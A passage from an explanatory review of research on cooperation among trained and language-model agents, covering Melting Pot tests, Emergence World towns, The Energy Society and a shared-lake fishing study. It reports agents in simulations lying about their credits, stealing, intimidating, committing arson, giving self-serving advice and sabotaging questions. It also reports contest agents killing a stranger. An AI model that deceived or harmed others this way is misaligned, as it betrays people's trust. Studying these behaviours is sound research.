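Couto and colleagues' results show that selection can favour traits that make cooperation less likely. They don't show that Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners would die out, because sensitivity is different from learning rate and Couto and colleagues mainly studied agents that could not respond to a partner's previous move.

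### Trained agents among strangers

Agents can also behave very differently with partners they didn't train with. Zhang and Zhao tested this by combining cooperators and defectors from separate training runs. Cooperators that had trained with learning defectors had a clustering score of 11.0 among randomly moving defectors, but only 7.9 among the defectors they had trained with. When Zhang and Zhao put these trained defectors among cooperators that had trained with randomly moving ones, clustering rose from 24.7 to 45.6 and the group's reward fell by half, from 1,759 to 883.

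Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests for this problem. Researchers can train agents for as long as they like in one of its worlds, including versions of the orchard and the river game. They then test the agents in the same world with unfamiliar partners and no further learning. The tests come in three forms:

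- In resident tests, the trained agents outnumber the strangers. These tests check whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders.
- In visitor tests, the strangers outnumber the trained agents, which have to adapt to how the others behave.
- In universalisation tests, copies of a single trained agent fill every place. An agent that relies on others to do a necessary job, such as cleaning the river, will do badly.

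The first version of *Melting Pot* had 21 worlds and about 85 tests. Du and colleagues report that *Melting Pot 2.0*, released in 2022, had more than 50 worlds and 250 tests. Its designers trained most of the strangers with special rewards to make them behave in particular ways. For example, one stranger in the river game cleans only when others are cleaning.

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues used Melting Pot to compare agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained on the group's average reward. The group-reward agents generally did worse with unfamiliar agents. In the Stag Hunt, with two of the three learning algorithms, group-reward agents scored about as well as individual-reward agents in training but much worse in the tests. The researchers explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

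The Stag Hunt payoffs above show why training can't prevent this. Suppose one agent always cooperates, and another cooperates until its partner defects, then defects from the next round on. In a group of cooperators, both earn 4 per round, so training favors neither. Over ten rounds with a defector, the first agent earns nothing and the second earns 9. An agent that never meets a defector in training has no reason to learn the safer strategy, and an agent that starts with that strategy may lose it.

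Training on individual rewards wasn't always better. In the river game, only agents trained for the group did significantly better than random agents. A good agent therefore has to cooperate with willing partners without letting others exploit it. Du and colleagues argue that a central difficulty in training such agents is exposing them to enough different behaviour. Weis and colleagues found that varied partners helped learners cooperate with each other, but those learners had trained together, so the result doesn't show whether they would cooperate with strangers.

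### The Melting Pot contest

In a 2023 contest, teams built agents for four of the Melting Pot worlds. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 tests the teams had not seen in full. Eight teams beat the best earlier method.

The winning entry used hand-written policies instead of learned ones. Its developers could watch where their agents failed and adjust the policies, which was easier because the four worlds had fairly simple rules. The top two teams did very well in some worlds and badly in others.

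Agents with high scores also didn't always cooperate with strangers. The ranking counted only the rewards of each team's own agents, and high-scoring teams often left the strangers with little. In one recorded game about dividing territory, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the land. Trivedi and colleagues found this problem especially severe among entries with hand-written rules, some of which could tell teammates from strangers. They recommend also measuring how well the strangers do.

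The contest organisers planned to use language-model agents next. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a similar test of how well such agents find and use opportunities for mutual gain in unfamiliar social situations.

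## Populations of language-model agents under scarcity

An agent that runs on a language model can discuss fishing quotas from the first step because its training text covers the subject, whereas a new reinforcement learner has to find out by trial and error that eating food is rewarded. In the studies below, the model's weights stay fixed during a run, so an agent adapts only through its context, which holds its saved memories, the messages it reads and what it sees happen to others.

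"Learning" here means that a record of past events changes what an agent does next. A researcher can test for it by deleting the record and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

Emergence is harder to establish with language-model agents. Even if nobody wrote a behaviour into the rules or rewards, an agent may have taken it from its prompt or training text. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they usually can't search the training text for every story that might have suggested a behaviour such as theft. James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates human populations, points out in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that language models learn from the internet, where people treat one another very differently from how they do in person. Agents that quarrel when food is short may therefore be imitating online arguments as much as responding to the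 shortage.

### Five towns of ten agents

In 2026, the New York company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. To recharge, an agent has to go home and spend credits. Agents start with three credits each and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on the awards. They can also ask for credits or steal up to ten at a time. A 70% vote can remove an agent or create a new one.

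The table combines the survivor numbers from this paper with the crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's online account. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson attack.

| Town | Model | Survivors | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | All four models | 3 | 352 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
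| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

Crime did not determine which towns survived. The Gemini town had the most crimes and lost no one, while the GPT agents committed only two crimes and died because they didn't do what they needed to stay alive. Gemini agents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day. The Grok agents' rate was at least as high over the four days their town lasted, but the difference was too small to explain why their town died out and the Gemini town didn't.

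No town added an agent. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a newcomer called Lux and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

The Claude town was peaceful but not especially generous. Its agents gave one another 0.81 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 4.44 in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues also checked agents' claims against the record of credits and found 18 cases in the Claude town where an agent falsely said it had no credits, more than in any other town. One lie told to five agents counts as five cases. The Claude town also lasted longer than some others. The Grok town had four such cases in its four days, so both towns averaged about one a day.

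Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several" times and report one representative run. They say that each town's general outcome was consistent across runs but that the numbers varied. Because the agents in a town affect one another, each run gives one observation of a town's outcome rather than ten. If "several" meant three, and the Claude town survived every time, its true rate of collapse could still plausibly be as high as 63%. One run also can't show whether 683 crimes is typical of a Gemini town. Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models, most of which were cheaper versions rather than the companies' best.

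AI Digest runs a separate, long-running group of agents called AI Village. Adam Binksmith of AI Digest told Shaastra that the project isn't a controlled experiment and compared it to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can study. Emergence AI controlled much more, but it reported only one run per town, so its results are also closer to case studies than to measurements of the models.

### Claude agents in the mixed town

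According to the company's online account, Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, likewise reports that they contributed to the crime there. According to the paper, the town's two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions.

Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed any violations. On day 10, it threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Flora and a second Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the town's violations.

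Akkil and colleagues call the change in Kade "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Akkil also told Shaastra that hugs and crimes both tend to spread from one agent to the next. But Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked its home, which looks more like retaliation than adopting a local custom. It would be better evidence that crime spreads if victims later attacked agents that had not harmed them.

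Kade committed no violations in the Claude town, but that record covers only 1,826 actions. If violations occurred independently at the rate seen in the mixed town, about a quarter of records that long would contain none. Kade's three violations in the mixed town all occurred in a single episode, which weakens the comparison further.

Grok agents changed much more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a low-violation majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same mixed town as living among a high-violation majority.

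Roles could also explain some of the difference. The mixed town's three Grok agents held only three of the ten roles, and its three Gemini agents had rates ranging from 0.6% to 7.8%. Researchers could separate the effects of model and role by running several mixed towns and assigning the models to different roles each time.

The crime counts are uncertain. The online account gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 28 arson attacks to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

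### What the prompts supplied

The published prompts partly explain the crime. Every agent has a need called influence, and the listed ways to restore it include punching and intimidation as well as hugging and kissing. The prompt describes physical violence as criminal and theft as illegal and risky, but it also explains how to steal. The instructions for arson limit it to cases where "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which encourages the model to treat the agent as a character in a story.

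Some roles also encourage conflict. The prompt instructs the conflict mediator to use physical confrontations and the intelligence specialist to take what it can.

The designers therefore gave the agents crimes they could commit, a motive for some of those crimes and a warning against them all. They left open how often agents would commit crimes, and against whom. All the towns had these instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the gap between no crimes and 683. But models may differ in how strongly the warning and the invitation affect their behavior. Rerunning the towns with violence removed from the list of ways to restore influence would show how much of the gap remains.

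The prompts differed between towns in one line, which included the words "Your brain is powered by" followed by the name of the model. If a model's training text describes how Claude or Grok usually behaves, an agent could act to match that description. The name and the model always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by telling Grok agents that they run on Claude, and Claude agents that they run on Grok.

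The same uncertainty affects the most dramatic episodes. According to Emergence AI, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The model could have written that in response to the agent's situation or because it suited the story so far.

### When writing uses up energy

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a simpler world in which agents spend energy whenever they write, including while they reason. The energy cost of a piece of writing is

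C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 30 units and a model of size 9 45 units.

In each round, an agent can attempt an exam question, donate energy or do nothing. Correct answers earn 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops, and only a donation can revive it. Before choosing, every agent recommends an action to each of the others.

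The competitive and cooperative settings differ mainly in one line of the prompt, the instruction to maximise either the agent's own energy or the group's total. The table shows averages over five runs of 30 rounds each.

| Model | Size | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
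| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive setting. In the cooperative setting, almost all donations went to the two larger models, and small agents sometimes ran out of energy after giving it away.

Cooperation hardly changed how long the group stayed active. The five averages add up to about 109 rounds in the competitive setting and 112 in the cooperative one, out of a possible 150. Donations mainly kept large agents active longer and made small ones drop out sooner.

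The agents' donations to one another were also a poor way to raise the group's total energy, which was their stated goal. In the cooperative setting, the largest model earned about 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so a donation of 100 units would earn back only about 36.

The prompt told agents which goal to pursue, so the donations show that agents responded to an instruction, not that survival pressure alone leads them to share. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions per round, agents in the competitive setting still never donated, and all three small agents lasted to the end.

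### Why the larger models ran out first

To find out whether the charge for writing was responsible, Hansen and colleagues removed model size from the formula that set it. Every agent then survived, and none donated. But the change also lowered the charge per token for every agent, to half its previous level for the smallest models and a third for the largest.

A better control would deduct energy from every model at the rate originally used for the small ones. If the agents behaved as they did in the competitive version of this test, the small models would gain between 1.07 and 1.38 units of energy per unit used, and the larger ones about 0.87 and 0.76. The larger models would still lose energy because they wrote more per unit gained. All five models are small enough to run locally, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies offer online.

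In the competitive setting, deleting the agents' memories raised the share of attempts made on hard questions from 38% to 57%. This is clear evidence that the agents had been learning through context, choosing easier work when they could see a record of their past failures.

The benefit of discussion is less clear. It probably helps agents avoid choosing the same question, but by much less than the raw counts suggest. Without recommendations, agents chose the same question 21.0 times per run in the competitive setting, up from 12.8, and 21.4 times in the cooperative one, up from 8.6. But agents also survived longer because they spent no energy on discussion, and when more agents are active, they are more likely to choose the same question. In the test that removed model size, all five agents stayed active and exchanged recommendations, and they still chose the same question about 19 or 20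 times per run.

Agents also gave self-serving advice. In the competitive setting, they more often recommended one question to several others while choosing something else themselves. If the others followed this advice, they would split a reward and the adviser would face less competition. Some agents in this setting also asked for donations, although every agent had instructions to maximise its own energy.

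Open sabotage was rare. An agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone, but only the Qwen3-8B agent did this, four times across all runs and only in the competitive setting. Because sabotage brought the saboteur no energy directly, its rarity is weak evidence that the agents would avoid harming others for gain.

### Altruistic and selfish groups at a lake

In *The Energy Society*, a new set of questions appears every round however many the agents answered before. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering*, studied a resource that agents can exhaust. Ten agents fish from one lake. After each harvest, the remaining stock R⁺ grows to

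R⁺ + rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K)

where K is the most fish the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. The stock grows by the largest amount when the lake is half full. If K is 100 (an invented figure), the lake then adds 5 fish per round in the harsh setting, where r = 0.2, and 15 in the rich setting, where r = 0.6.

An agent's catch depends on its effort and the number of fish left. Each agent must eat a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings fall below zero. Agents can see how some of the others are doing, pay to punish one of them, and vote on a shared fishing rule. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone or the first agent starves, so a short survival time can mean that agents fished too little.

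The researchers first simulated agents that followed fixed mathematical rules and copied others with higher payoffs. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh setting because they left more fish to breed. Mixed groups lasted longest in the rich setting because their members began with a wider range of behaviour, which let copying spread a suitable level of fishing more quickly.

The researchers made language-model agents altruistic or selfish by giving each a starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They tested seven models and ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds per run.

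In the harsh setting, altruistic groups again lasted longer if they used one of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o). Groups using smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. Evidence of a general difference between models is modest, because only one pair, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, differed significantly.

In the rich setting, mixed groups were not consistently best. The agents read about successful neighbours but didn't copy their strategies directly, and they tended to stay close to their starting beliefs. Altruistic groups using smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little. DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups stopped at around 30 rounds regardless of how they began.

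These runs also give a rough measure of how much the starting prompt matters. In the rich setting, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruistic agents accounted for 2%. In the harsh setting, the effect of starting beliefs depended on the model. But one sentence about values is a small part of a prompt, and these results don't mean that agents would ignore a direct instruction about how much to fish.

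### Voting and copying

Gupta and colleagues then removed the shared rule, the information about successful neighbours, or both, in groups using three of the models. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds, those that could only learn from neighbours lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Selfish groups that could only vote lasted an average of 38.2 rounds.

Copying a successful neighbour can spread overfishing, because the agent that takes the most fish looks successful until the stock runs low. Voting lets agents agree on a limit before that happens. With voting alone, however, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

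The design included the vote and the option to punish. The agents chose the wording of their rules and whether to follow them, but they didn't have to invent a way of making collective decisions.

### Recognising a familiar game

Language models may do well in a simulation because they recognise it. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the tragedy of the commons appear in many books and articles, so a model can produce a well-known strategy without working out the consequences. Gupta and colleagues warn that a benchmark with openly stated rewards may test such recall.

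Two earlier experiments from 2024 are open to this objection. In GovSim, language-model agents shared a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, and could talk and reflect on what had happened. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, cooperation improved when the prompt explained that the lake would be empty if everyone fished above a certain amount. This prompt gave agents the main reasoning that the experiment might otherwise have tested. The other experiment used the donor game, the game of costs and benefits from the mathematical models. The game and its standard solutions, such as reciprocity and reputation, are widely known.

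Gupta and colleagues' own agents received no payoff formula and had to infer the effects of fishing from what happened. That makes recall less useful, but a shared lake with a limited stock of fish is still a familiar story, and the phrase "future generations" suggests its usual moral of restraint. The altruistic groups that starved beside a healthy lake may have been following that moral when they needed to fish more.

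A stricter test would disguise the resource and vary the rule for regrowth. Restraint would preserve the stock in one version, but in another the stock would grow back faster after heavy harvesting. Agents that reasoned from their observations would learn to harvest more in the second version, while agents that relied on the familiar story about restraint would hold back in both.

The OpenSocialJax orchard partly addresses this by hiding its rules. Even so, agents running on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 lost confidence in saving apples because they expected the others to take them. Recognising a commons may help a model work out what the group should do, but each agent still has to trust the others to do it.
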